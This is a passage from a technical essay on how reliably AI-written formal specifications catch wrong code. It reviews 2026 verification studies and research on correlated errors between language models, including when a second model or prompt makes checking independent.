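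The escape rate has two parts. Let *w* be the probability that the specification is too weak to rule out the wrong code. Let *c* be the probability that a specification that is not too weak has the same error as the code. Then

*e* = *w* + (1 − *w*)*c*.

For example, of 1,000 programs with *q* = 0.10, *w* = 0.20 and *c* = 0.25, 900 are correct, and the verifier accepts them. Of the 100 wrong programs, 20 pass because the specification is weak. A quarter of the other 80 (20 programs) pass because of a shared error. The escape rate is therefore 0.40, and 40 of the 940 accepted programs (4.3%) are wrong, compared with 10% without any check.

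Now suppose that a different author writes the specifications and never makes the same errors as the programmer, so that *c* falls to 0. Twenty wrong programs still pass because the specifications are as weak as before, and they make up 2.2% of the accepted code. Changing the author can lower *c*, but the new author may leave just as much unsaid. How much the change is worth depends on *w*, as the same calculation shows for *q* = 0.10:

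| Probability that the specification is too weak (*w*) | Wrong share of accepted code, *c* = 0.25 | Wrong share of accepted code, *c* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.20 | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| 0.80 | 8.6% | 8.2% |

Having the specification written by someone who shares none of the programmer's errors makes little difference when the specification is very weak, but when it is detailed, the check catches more than four fifths of the wrong code that would otherwise pass.

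The assumption that all correct code passes is optimistic, as the rhombus example shows. If the verifier in the first example accepts only half of the correct programs, it passes 450 correct programs and the same 40 wrong ones, so the share of accepted programs that are wrong rises from 4.3% to 8.2%.

The value of 0.25 for *c* is only an illustration, but an old experiment with human programmers gives a similar number. In the reactor project with teams in England, Norway and Finland, two of the faults caused by the requirement each appeared in two of the three versions, and Bishop reports five others that each appeared in one. Counting each fault once for every version that contained it gives nine misreadings. For a misreading picked at random, the chance that a randomly chosen other team made the same mistake is two in nine, or 22%. Seven faults are far too few for a reliable estimate, and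 comparison could not have revealed a mistake that all three teams shared.

Completely separating the authors does not reduce *c* to zero, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave for pairs of programs. If six out of ten people misread the voucher rule, a specification writer who has never met the programmer still has a 60% chance of misreading it. In that case, the shop should rewrite the rule before looking for another author.

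Letting one author see the other's work can raise *c* further. In *The use of self checks and voting in software error detection*, Leveson, Cha and colleagues (1990) separated checks written before seeing the code from checks written after. They had 24 programmers first write checks for an aerospace program from the requirement alone, then add checks to an existing program. In Qian and colleagues' procedure the code follows the specification, so a misreading in the specification can pass into the code, while in Wang and colleagues' procedure a mistake in the code can pass into the specification.

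A practical reason to show the specification writer the code is that nobody can write a loop invariant without knowing the loop. A loop invariant is a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop, and a proof tool usually needs one to prove something about the loop. The precondition and postcondition do not depend on the loop, so an author can write them from the requirement alone and finalize them before anybody adds the invariants. Qian and colleagues separate them from the invariants in this way, so that repairs can change the invariants but not what the code has to achieve.

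### The average of an empty list

Suppose the web shop wants to show the average rating of each product. The programmer adds up the ratings and divides by how many there are. For a product that nobody has rated, the program divides zero by zero. Depending on the language, it crashes or returns a value that means "not a number".

The specification in this case is a type. If its author also forgets about new products, it will probably be

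average : List of Number → Number

The type checker accepts the code because its rules treat a sum divided by a count as a number. It does not check whether the count can be zero. The type contains the same mistake as the code, since it specifies a number for every list and an empty list has no average.

A second author who thinks of new products could write either of these types instead:

average : NonEmptyList of Number → Number

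average : List of Number → Optional Number

The first type allows only lists with at least one rating. The programmer's function takes an ordinary list, so in a language that distinguishes the two kinds of list, the checker reports a mismatch. If the programmer then changes the function to take a non-empty list, the calculation is correct without any changes, but the product page must handle unrated products before calling the function.

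With the second type, the result is either a number or an explicit "none", which the page could display as "no ratings yet", for example. In Rust, a number and an optional number are different types, so the compiler rejects the original code. Python type checkers treat an ordinary number as a valid optional number and accept the faulty code unchanged. Even in Rust, the programmer can satisfy the compiler by marking the result as present without testing for an empty list. The optional type shows that the two authors disagree, but the programmer still has to work out why.

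Sometimes the verifier can catch a case that both authors have forgotten. In Qian and colleagues' Rust and Python tasks, the verifiers also check that the program cannot crash. This check would find a division by zero that stops the program, even if nobody had mentioned empty lists. It would not catch the mistake if the programmer had avoided the crash by returning 0 for an empty list. New products would then appear with the worst possible rating, and the proof would succeed if the specification also required 0.

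Most misreadings do not change what kind of value a program returns, so a coarse type often accepts wrong code. The launch interceptor program returns 241 yes-or-no values. A type that requires 241 such values accepts the students' programs that compared cosines and the AI programs that calculated the wrong circle, because a wrong answer is still a yes or a no. Eight of the sixteen AI programs that failed on exactly the same inputs were in Rust, and all eight passed its compiler's strict type checks.

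Asking someone else to write the type would not have changed this, because the task leaves hardly any choice. Even an author who understood the geometry perfectly would have written a type with 241 yes-or-no values. For mistakes of this kind, *w* is close to 1. The check is 1/*e* times as likely to accept correct code as wrong code, where *e* is the escape rate. That is 2.5 times as likely at an escape rate of 0.40, but only 1.05 times at 0.95. Agreement between the code and a type this coarse is therefore almost no evidence that either author understood the task.

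### Separate specifications before AI

Ramamoorthy, Mok and colleagues (1981), in *Application of a Methodology for the Development and Validation of Reliable Process Control Software*, wrote their two independent specifications for a pilot program with features typical of the software that protects nuclear power plants. They compared the two by symbolic execution, which means working through a description with symbols instead of particular numbers. In the web shop, one specification might make postage free when the total *t* is at least 50 euros, and the other when *t* is more than 50. Working through both with the symbol *t* shows that they differ only at *t* = 50, a value that a random test might never try.

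Knight and Leveson recognised that this procedure could find mistakes in a specification before they reached the programs. It can also reveal weakness, because the two specifications will differ wherever one author covers a case that the other left open. If a developer keeps both specifications and requires the code to satisfy them, wrong code passes only if neither specification rules it out. If each specification has a 0.20 probability of being too weak and their omissions are independent, the probability that both are too weak is 0.04. Using a second specification in this way can lower *w* as well as *c*, whereas replacing one author with another may change only *c*.

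But authors can forget the same case just as they can misread the same sentence. Ramamoorthy and colleagues assumed independence and did not measure how often this happens. However, they also validated the specifications against the functional requirements, which can reveal an error that both specifications share if the person doing the validation reads the requirement correctly.

Kelly and Avizienis varied the language of the specification instead of its author. They used English, OBJ (a formal language based on algebra) and PDL (a semi-formal notation for program designs). Avizienis later described the three specifications as "derived together" and distinguished them from another project's pair, which came from two independent efforts.

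The specifications also differed in how much of the solution they prescribed. According to Knight and Leveson, the PDL specification was 73 pages long, while the programs written from it averaged 300 lines. They attribute the length to design information, which programmers are likely to copy along with any mistakes in it.

Writing one specification in three languages can still be useful, because a formal notation may force the author to settle a case that an English sentence leaves open. But if the author believes that a voucher does not reduce what the customer has spent, all three specifications will give the customer free postage.

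## What AI models get wrong when they write specifications

How much wrong code a specification lets through depends on who writes it and what they see while writing. Four 2026 studies of specifications written by AI models report headline success rates from about 25% to 97%. The lowest rate comes from Wang and colleagues, who gave models a requirement and code that might be wrong, without telling them whether the code was correct.

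### Specifications written next to faulty code

Wang and colleagues collected 1,403 C programs that people submitted as solutions to 500 programming contest problems; 500 of the programs were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and DeepSeek-v4-pro) wrote specifications for them in ACSL, a notation for stating what C code should do. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that each program met its specification. If a program is wrong, the proof should fail, because the code contradicts a faithful specification.

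But a failed proof does not show that the specification is faithful. To find out what the specifications required, the researchers used a companion tool that turns a specification into checks and stops the program when it violates one. They ran each wrong program with these checks on up to 40 of the contest's test inputs, giving priority to inputs on which the program fails. They then sorted the specifications by these rules:

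| Verifier's verdict on the wrong program | Wrong outputs that the checks let through | Right outputs that the checks stopped | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Under 60% | Any share | Correct |
| Rejected | 60% or more | Any share | Wrong |
| Accepted | 60% or more | 10% or less | Weak |
| Accepted | Under 60% | Any share | Misled |
| Accepted | Any share | Over 10% | Misled |

A specification stayed unclassified if fewer than half of its tests would run or if too many timed out. The results for the 903 wrong programs were:

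| Specification | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not valid ACSL | 176 | 413 | 390 |
| Correct | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Wrong | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Misled | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Unclassified | 303 | 82 | 116 |

Each model gave about a quarter of the wrong programs a valid specification that agreed with the requirement. GPT-5.5 made far fewer notation mistakes than the other two, but it wrote hardly any more correct specifications.

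The figure of a quarter is rough. GPT-5.5 tends to write elaborate specifications that the testing tool cannot handle, and some of its 303 unclassified ones may be correct. The researchers classified 50 of its specifications by hand and judged 15 to be correct, while the tests had found only 7. But the rule for "correct" is lenient, because a specification that forbids every output, even the right ones, would satisfy it.

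Misled specifications, which follow the faulty code, outnumbered weak ones by 111 to 74.

However, the tests are a doubtful way to tell these two classes apart. Once the verifier has proved that a program meets its specification, running the program should not violate the specification, except on inputs that the precondition excludes or where the two tools treat arithmetic differently. A specification that copied the code's fault exactly would accept every wrong output, so the rules would class it as weak. The classification by hand is better evidence, and it also found more misled specifications than weak ones, 48 against 27 out of 150.

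### Few wrong programs passed, but few correct ones did either

Frama-C accepted a wrong program in 185 of 2,709 cases, an escape rate of 6.8%. This seems low until one compares it with what happened to the correct programs:

| Structure of the program | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No branches or loops | 60% | 28% |
| Branches but no loops | 54% | 18% |
| Single loops | 13% | 4% |
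| Nested loops | 1% | 0.5% |
| All programs | 18% | 7% |

The escape rate falls as programs become more complex because the verifier can prove almost nothing about complex ones, so the lower rate is weak evidence that the specifications were better. Among programs without loops, where proofs often succeed, 22% of the wrong ones passed verification.

Overall, a correct program was 2.7 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. The ratio was 6.9 with GPT-5.5's specifications but only 1.6 with GPT-5.4-mini's. If one in ten submitted programs were wrong, wrong programs would make up 1.6% of those accepted with GPT-5.5's specifications and 6.5% with GPT-5.4-mini's. A successful proof against GPT-5.5's specifications is therefore useful evidence that a program is correct, but only a quarter of the correct programs were proved.

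Wang and colleagues also tried HoarePrompt, which uses no formal specifications. A model describes in ordinary language what is true after each step of the program, then judges whether the program meets the requirement. On a sample of 557 programs, GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the wrong ones. Its formal specifications accepted a smaller share of wrong programs, 3.7% of all 903, but rejected three quarters of the correct ones. The informal method was more useful for sorting good programs from bad, although its verdict is a model's opinion and not a proof.

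### What changes when the author sees the code

Wang and colleagues varied what the models saw when they wrote specifications for the correct programs. Of 1,500 specifications, 341 led to a successful proof when the models saw only the code, 277 when they saw the code and the requirement, and 139 when they saw the requirement and just the function's name, inputs and output type. For programs with loops, only 5 of 1,179 proofs succeeded when the models had not seen the code, because they could not write invariants for loops they had not seen.

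Proofs can succeed more often without the specifications being more faithful. In the rhombus example, GPT-5.5 copied the program's formula into the specification when it saw only the code, and the proof succeeded at once. The proof could have succeeded just as easily if the formula had been wrong.

Wang and colleagues never hid the code of a wrong program from the models, so their results do not show how many of the 111 misled specifications would disappear if the models saw only the requirement. Research on tests suggests that hiding the code could have a large effect, since a test is a very small specification that gives the right output for one input. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an earlier study in which tests generated from faulty code inherited its faults, which lowered fault detection from 25% to about 14%.

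Even correct code can influence a specification. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs and Test Oracles* (2026) compares specifications written by AI models with those written by experts for 110 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Some of the models' postconditions were closer to the implementation than the experts'. In some cases the code passed the verifier even though the postcondition was weak or missing, and only additional tests revealed the problem.

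Wang and colleagues tested a two-stage workflow in which a model first works out from the requirement alone what the program should do, and only then sees the code. By itself, the workflow barely changed the number of correct specifications for wrong programs, which went from 676 to 680. For correct programs, the number of successful proofs fell from 277 to 248.

The researchers then added up to three rounds of repair. After each round, the model received the verifier's messages, and a model acting as judge decided whether to continue. The judge could stop even after a failed proof if it rated the specification faithful. The number of correct specifications for wrong programs rose to 799, or 29%, and the number of successful proofs for correct programs rose to 364.

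Most of this gain came from better notation. Repair increased the number of valid specifications for wrong programs from 1,695 to 2,205, but the share of valid ones that were correct fell from 40% to 36%. GPT-5.5 wrote 256 correct specifications in two stages without repair and 251 with it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the verifier's messages can lead the model to fit a specification to the faulty code. This is possible in their workflow because the model sees the code when it writes the actual specification in the second stage. They did not test a stricter separation, in which the postcondition is finalized before the model sees any code.

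Human programmers wrote all 903 wrong programs, so a misled specification shows only that a model copied a fault it could see. The model might not have made the same mistake on its own, the way two people can independently misread the voucher rule. Measuring such shared blind spots would require wrong programs written by one model and specifications written by another author who had never seen those programs, and none of the four studies has this combination.

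### One model for the specification and the code

Qian and colleagues had each model write the specification before the code, so that faulty code could not mislead the model. They used 400 problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python.

They measured coverage, which is the share of the conditions on their hand-compiled list that the specification captured. They also counted how many programs the verifier accepted, and how many of these had a specification that captured every condition on the list, which they call joint success. In a separate run, they gave the models a complete specification and asked only for the code. Averaged over four models, the results were:

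| Language | Coverage | Programs verified | Joint success | Verified with a supplied specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 51% | 56% | 17% | 78% |
| Java | 77% | 82% | 47% | 95% |
| Rust | 68% | 72% | 49% | 83% |
| Python | 90% | 75% | 63% | 92% |
| All | 72% | 71% | 44% | 87% |

Of the verified programs, 38% had passed a specification that left something out, and among C programs, the figure was 70%. In one Python problem, a function had to return one value if a flag was true and another if it was false. Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest of the four models, specified only the first case. Code that returned the right value for a true flag would have passed, whatever it returned for a false one.

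These percentages are not escape rates, because Qian and colleagues did not check how many of the verified programs were wrong. Code often does the right thing even if its specification does not require it. Their automatic comparison also gives no credit for conditions it cannot interpret, so it may underrate some specifications.

The share of verified programs rose from 71% when models wrote their own specifications to 87% when the specifications were supplied. These figures understate the gap, because the supplied specifications were all complete. If only verified programs with complete specifications are counted, the share rose from 44% to 87%. The clearest example is Moonshot's model Kimi-K2.7-Code, which produced 91 verified Rust programs with its own specifications and 91 with the supplied ones, but only 57 of the first group had a complete specification.

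Asking the models to list all the conditions before writing the specification raised coverage from 72% to 78%, but the share of verified programs fell from 71% to 66% because a fuller specification is harder to prove. When Qian and colleagues also let the models repair their code, 76% of the programs passed verification and joint success reached 49%.

A failed proof can also reveal a gap in a specification. One C function takes two memory addresses and increases the number at the first by the number at the second. Claude Sonnet 5's fuller specification also required the second number to stay the same. The verifier could not prove this because the specification allowed the two addresses to be the same, in which case the second number would change too. The model's shorter specification had passed without revealing this case.

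### Testing a specification before anyone writes the code

The most favourable result comes from *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kafle and colleagues, 2026). Its system, LeetProof, has a model write a specification in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and about ten test cases, each with an input and the expected output. After a model has reviewed the draft specification, and before any code exists, the system checks that the specification allows each test's input and expected output, and no other output for that input.

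The last of these checks is aimed at weak specifications. One task was to decide whether a list could result from sorting some numbers and then rotating them, which moves numbers from one end of the list to the other. A draft postcondition allowed the program to answer "true" only if the list had this property. Random testing found that the draft also allowed "false" for the list 1, 2, 3, where the right answer is "true". A program that always answered "false" would have met this specification.

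Feng and colleagues compared LeetProof's specifications for 188 problems with the hand-written ones in VERINA, a published benchmark. For 150 problems, or 80%, an AI prover showed that the two were logically equivalent. The researchers examined the other 38 themselves:

| Reason for the difference | Problems |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's specification was at fault | 16 |
| The preconditions differed harmlessly | 14 |
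| The requirement was ambiguous | 3 |
| LeetProof's specification was stricter than necessary | 2 |
| LeetProof's specification was wrong | 3 |

The researchers count all but the last two groups as matching the requirement and report a rate of 97.4%. (The table gives 183 out of 188, or 97.3%.) Only the 150 equivalent specifications are backed by a proof, while the other 33 depend on the researchers' judgement of their own system. But 15 of the 16 complaints about VERINA's specifications have been accepted and dealt with, which is good support for the largest group among those 33.

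The tests also found 18 defects in the 161 specifications of CLEVER, another published benchmark. Of the 34 defects in the two benchmarks, 28 were postconditions that allowed too much. So weak specifications are common even in benchmarks that researchers built. A developer who replaces an AI author with a human one should still expect some weak specifications.

Seven faulty or overly strict specifications got past the reviewing model, and random testing caught only two of them. The three wrong ones that remained forbade something they should have allowed, but only in rare cases that no test covered. Testing can also miss errors because the same model writes both the specification and the expected outputs. If it misreads the voucher rule, its test cases will list free postage as the correct output for the customer with the voucher, and the wrong specification will pass.

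### Specifications against adversarial tests

Tests from an outside source avoid this problem. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site where competitors can try to break each other's solutions with inputs known as hacks. The hacks provide invalid inputs and wrong outputs produced by real programs, both of which ordinary test collections lack.

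The models wrote specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, from the problem statement alone. They could run the verifier and revise their drafts, with a limit of 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. A specification succeeded only if it accepted every valid input and correct output and rejected every invalid input and wrong output, across an average of about 230 tests per problem. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models succeeded on between 21.5% and 25.5%.

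In one problem, a program must divide a range of whole numbers into pairs that have no common divisor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that the two numbers in a pair not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6. In another, the program must choose four sticks that form a rectangle and make a certain ratio as small as possible. The same model's specification required a rectangle but didn't require the smallest ratio. Gemini made the opposite mistake on a third problem, writing a complicated postcondition that rejected correct answers.

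If the tests had left out invalid inputs and wrong outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate would have been 76.6% instead of 57.8%. Nearly half of its failures were therefore specifications that accepted all the correct examples but also accepted at least one invalid input or wrong output.

Such mistakes do not always mean that the model misunderstood the problem. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification and asked it to write a Python program for each instead. It solved 153 (82%). A model that can find suitable pairs can evidently work with common divisors, but its specification failed because it left out part of what its program would have done.

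GPT-5.3-Codex's success also varied from one attempt to the next. It tried all 581 problems three times and succeeded on about 57% each time, but it solved 76% at least once and only 35% every time. If the three attempts had failed independently, all three would have failed on about 8% of the problems, but they all failed on 24%. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts such an excess when some problems are much harder than others.

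GPT-5.3-Codex did not reliably judge its own specifications either. Of 191 that passed the verifier's syntax checks but failed a test, it labeled 49 correct.

### Why the success rates differ

The four headline figures measure different things:

| | What the author sees | Languages | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Requirement and faulty code | C | A valid specification that contradicts the faulty code | 24–26% |
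| Qian and colleagues | Requirement | C, Java, Rust, Python | A complete specification and code that verifies against it | 44% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Requirement | Rust | Passing every test, including hacks | 22–78% |
| Feng and colleagues | Requirement | Lean | Equivalence, or a difference the researchers accept | 97% |

Seeing faulty code only partly explains Wang and colleagues' low figure. Specifications misled by faulty code were 4% of the total, while 36% were not valid ACSL. The models wrote each specification in one pass, with step-by-step reasoning switched off and no chance to correct syntax errors, whereas Feng and Agarwal let their models revise. C programs are also hard to specify, because a specification often has to state which parts of memory the program may read or change. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, the same four models covered 90% of the conditions in Python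 but only 51% in C. The problems in each language were different, so the language may not explain all of that gap.

Feng's result differs from Agarwal's partly because the two studies treat preconditions differently. Suppose the web shop's requirement rules out negative order totals but the specification does not. The code then has to satisfy the postcondition for more inputs than necessary, which makes the proof harder but does not let a wrong program through. Feng and colleagues accept such differences, as does Qian and colleagues' coverage measure, but Agarwal and colleagues count them as failures.

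If LeetProof had to match the requirement exactly, its rate would fall from 97% to between 80% and 88%, depending on whether one counts the 16 problems where the benchmark was at fault. That is not far above Gemini's 78%. Task difficulty could explain the remaining gap, since Gemini succeeded on 90% of the easiest Codeforces problems but only half of the hard ones.

All of these tasks have clearer requirements than most software. A contest problem usually states the permitted inputs and gives worked examples, because thousands of competitors have to understand it the same way. A web shop's owner who writes "free for customers who spend 50 euros or more" gives neither, so a model's specification of that requirement is likely to be less faithful than on any of these benchmarks.

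## Whether a second model or a second prompt makes the specification independent

A developer who has an AI model write code must also decide who writes the specification. The author could be the same model in the same conversation, the same model in a new conversation, another company's model or a person. None of the 2026 studies of AI-written specifications shows how much this choice matters, because none compares code and specifications written by one model with code and specifications written by two different models. Any answer is therefore an inference from related tasks, such as writing programs, reviewing texts, checking solutions and answering exam questions.

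### What each degree of separation removes

| Who writes the specification | What this removes | What the two authors still share |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in the same conversation | Nothing | The visible code and everything below |
| A fresh instance that cannot see the code | The visible code and chance decisions from the conversation | The model's habits |
| The same model with another prompt or role | The wording of the instructions | The model's habits |
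| Another model from the same developer | Habits of the one model | The developer's data and training methods |
| Another developer's model | The first developer's own data and methods | Public training data |
| A person | Training data | Points that most readers get wrong |
| A published standard or recorded data | The requirement's ambiguity, for cases it covers | Mistakes in the standard or the data |

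All the authors except the last work from the same requirement and have to guess wherever it is ambiguous, as with the voucher rule.

An author who sees the code may simply describe it, as the models did in Wang and colleagues' misled specifications. A fresh instance that receives only the requirement cannot do this. It may also read the voucher rule differently, because AI models choose their words partly at random. Within one conversation, the model's first reading carries over into the specification.

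GPT-5.3-Codex made repeated attempts at specifications in Agarwal and colleagues' study, and its success rates imply that when one attempt failed, another attempt at the same specification failed about two thirds of the time. A fresh instance repeats the same mistake at most that often, since two specifications can be wrong in different ways.

Some of the remaining mistakes are ones that a particular model tends to make. For one contest problem that Nogueira and colleagues examined by hand, a single small model wrote 11 of the 34 faulty programs. Switching to another model would avoid these mistakes if the other model doesn't also tend to make them.

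### A fresh conversation or a new prompt

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared several of these degrees of separation for reviewing, where the second author looks for errors instead of writing a specification. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model then planted five errors in each text. Each kind of reviewer went through every text three times:

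| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, in the original conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude, reviewing a second time | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Claude, new session, text and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Claude, new session, text only | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, text only | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text only | 29.3% | 29.2% |
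| GPT-5.4, text only | 39.8% | 27.5% |

On a score that combines both columns, only the repeated review differed significantly from Claude's text-only review in a new session. Reviewing in a new session instead of the original conversation made almost no difference.

A fresh instance could still matter more for specifications. Claude planted the errors after the original conversation, so the conversation contained no reasoning in their favour. But if a model misreads the voucher rule while writing code, the conversation contains that misreading, which a fresh instance would not see.

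Combining two models looked more useful. In the best runs, which are the ones Song highlights, one text-only review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. Over all runs, the mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and the Claude pairs found 30% to 43%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, with 76 errors against 82 on the 29 texts where both could be compared. Much of the gain may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude, and not from combining different models.

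The two models' oversights were also correlated. Claude missed 94 errors in the highlighted run, and GPT-5.4 missed 69% of those, compared with 57% of all the errors. Both were bad at noticing omissions, which are a common fault in specifications. Claude found 48% of the factual errors but 19% of the missing functions. GPT-5.4, when it also had the original request, found 58% of the factual errors and 21% of the missing functions.

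These numbers are less reliable than they look. A program judged whether each finding matched a planted error, and it could give credit for the right line number alone. It also compared the findings with Korean descriptions, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the highlighted run were in English, so it may have undercounted Claude's successes. Song could not check Claude's reviews against the model's raw output and excluded one run because its origin was uncertain.

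Changing only the prompt is even less promising. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, it had almost no effect on which tests a model's programs failed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites similar work by Wu and colleagues, who found that one model's programs stayed similar even with new prompts or more randomness. A better prompt can still strengthen a specification by reducing omissions, but it doesn't make the specification's author any more independent of the programmer. When Qian and colleagues asked models to list all the conditions first, the specifications covered more of them.

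### Checkers from the same family and from another one

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) had 37 AI models from seven families check each other's solutions to nine sets of problems, including school mathematics, Sudoku and science questions. None of the sets involved programming. The checker saw the problem and the proposed answer and labeled the answer correct or incorrect.

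They measured how much a developer gains by using only the answers that the checker accepts:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

Suppose that 70% of a model's answers are correct and that the checker accepts 90% of those. If the checker also accepts 70% of the wrong answers, then 75% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 5 percentage points. If it instead accepts 40% of the wrong answers, then 84% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 14 points. The share of wrong answers accepted corresponds to the escape rate of a specification.

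Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more when a model in the same family checked them, and most when the checker came from another family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Lu and colleagues also compared the text of twelve models' solutions. The more a checker's own solutions resembled those it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted.

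Favouritism may not be the only reason that self-checking achieves so little. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for two older families. Another check may add little when a model has already checked its answer.

Lu and colleagues sometimes counted models from the same developer as separate families. They separated Qwen2.5 from Qwen3, although both come from Alibaba, and even put the versions of a model before and after its final training in different families. So the experiment supports using a dissimilar model, but it cannot show how much it helps to choose one from a different company. A checker may also find a solution convincing because it looks familiar, which cannot happen to a specification writer who never sees the code.

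The gain also depended on the task. It was larger for problems such as Sudoku, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, and smaller for factual questions, where the checker needs the same knowledge as the solver. Specifications probably vary in the same way. Someone can specify that a list must be in order without knowing how to sort it, but whoever specifies the postage needs to know what the shop means by "spend", just as the programmer does.

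### How often different models give the same wrong answer

The probability of a shared error, *c*, is the product of two others:

*c* = P(the second author is also wrong) × P(the mistakes match, if both are wrong),

where both probabilities apply to cases that the programmer got wrong. If the second author is also wrong half of the time and 60% of those mistakes match, *c* is 0.30.

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly choose the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average rate was 60%, compared with 33% for picking randomly among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

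They then estimated how this agreement varies with the models' features. On the first leaderboard, accuracy mattered far more than the developer. Their estimates imply that two models from different companies give the same wrong answer to 74% of the questions they both get wrong if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and to 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. Having the same developer adds only 2 percentage points. On the other leaderboard, having the same developer added 7 points and having the same architecture added 8, both more than the difference of about 5 points between accurate and inaccurate pairs.

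Coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models differ. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the set. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

But comparing these figures with random guessing exaggerates how alike the models are. Exam questions often contain one wrong option that is much more tempting than the others, so two people who have never met might both choose it. Eckhardt and Lee made the same point about hard inputs.

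Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including some as recent as GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. For each pair of models, they accounted for tempting wrong answers by using the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question drew models towards them. They then scored the pair on a scale where 0 means no more matching mistakes than expected and 1 means that the two give the same wrong answer whenever either is wrong.

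Tieman and Markou also wanted to predict which models fail together without looking at the test questions. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and ran pairs of answers through a compression program. Compression shortens text by reusing repeated patterns, so two texts with shared patterns compress better together than separately. They then repeated this with the characters of every answer shuffled and subtracted the similarity that remained, leaving only the part that depends on the order of the text.

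The most similar pairs of models by this measure scored 0.167 for matching mistakes, and the most different pairs scored 0.086. Choosing a dissimilar model may halve the excess over chance, but even the most different pairs stayed above chance. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict matching mistakes, as pairs with the most similar meanings scored 0.141 and those with the least similar scored 0.139. The link with compression held on all ten sets after allowing for accuracy and meaning, but the average rank correlation was a modest −0.22. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models this way produces a more reliable system.

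The second author's mistakes affect correct code too. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models' answers, some wrong answers passed, particularly those of models from the same company as the grading model. Correct answers also failed wherever the grading model was mistaken. This setup resembles writing a specification without seeing the code, because the grading model answers the question without looking at the other answers.

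### Whether stronger models err more alike

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that better models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Their measure starts from the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are right:

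κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For example, two models that each get 90% of four-option questions right, with independent mistakes, would agree on about 81% of them. If they actually agree on 87%, κ is about 0.30. (The actual calculation also uses the probability each model gives to every option.) κ rose with the models' accuracy. Harder questions made the models only slightly more alike, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

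Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for programs, with stronger models failing less like the others. Both results can be true, because a strong model can differ from weak models and still resemble other strong ones. Goel and colleagues compared strong models with equally strong ones, while Nogueira and colleagues averaged each model's similarity to all the others, so they compared strong models mostly with weaker ones.

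The programming study's measure of shared failures, *Z*, also makes programs with unequal failure rates look less alike than they are. Suppose a strong model's program fails one of ten tests, and a weak model's program fails that test and four more. The strong program never fails alone, so the weak one would be useless as a check on it. Yet *Z* is only 1 for this pair, compared with 3 for two programs that fail the same five tests. The pair that seemed least alike, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, was similarly unequal, since 80% of GPT-OSS's retained programs passed every test, compared with only 45% of Gemini's.

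The two kinds of study also measure different things. The programming study counts two programs as failing together if both fail the same test, even if their wrong outputs differ. The 2025 studies measure whether the answers match. As models improve, they may stop making careless mistakes, which are mostly random, but keep making the most tempting ones. Two models would then fail together less often, but when they did, their answers would match more often.

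Mistakes in the answer keys could add to the 2025 trend. A key that is wrong on 2 of 100 questions hardly affects the results for a model marked wrong on 40. For a model marked wrong on 6, those 2 could be a third of its apparent mistakes, and two such models would seem to make the same mistakes on questions both had answered correctly.

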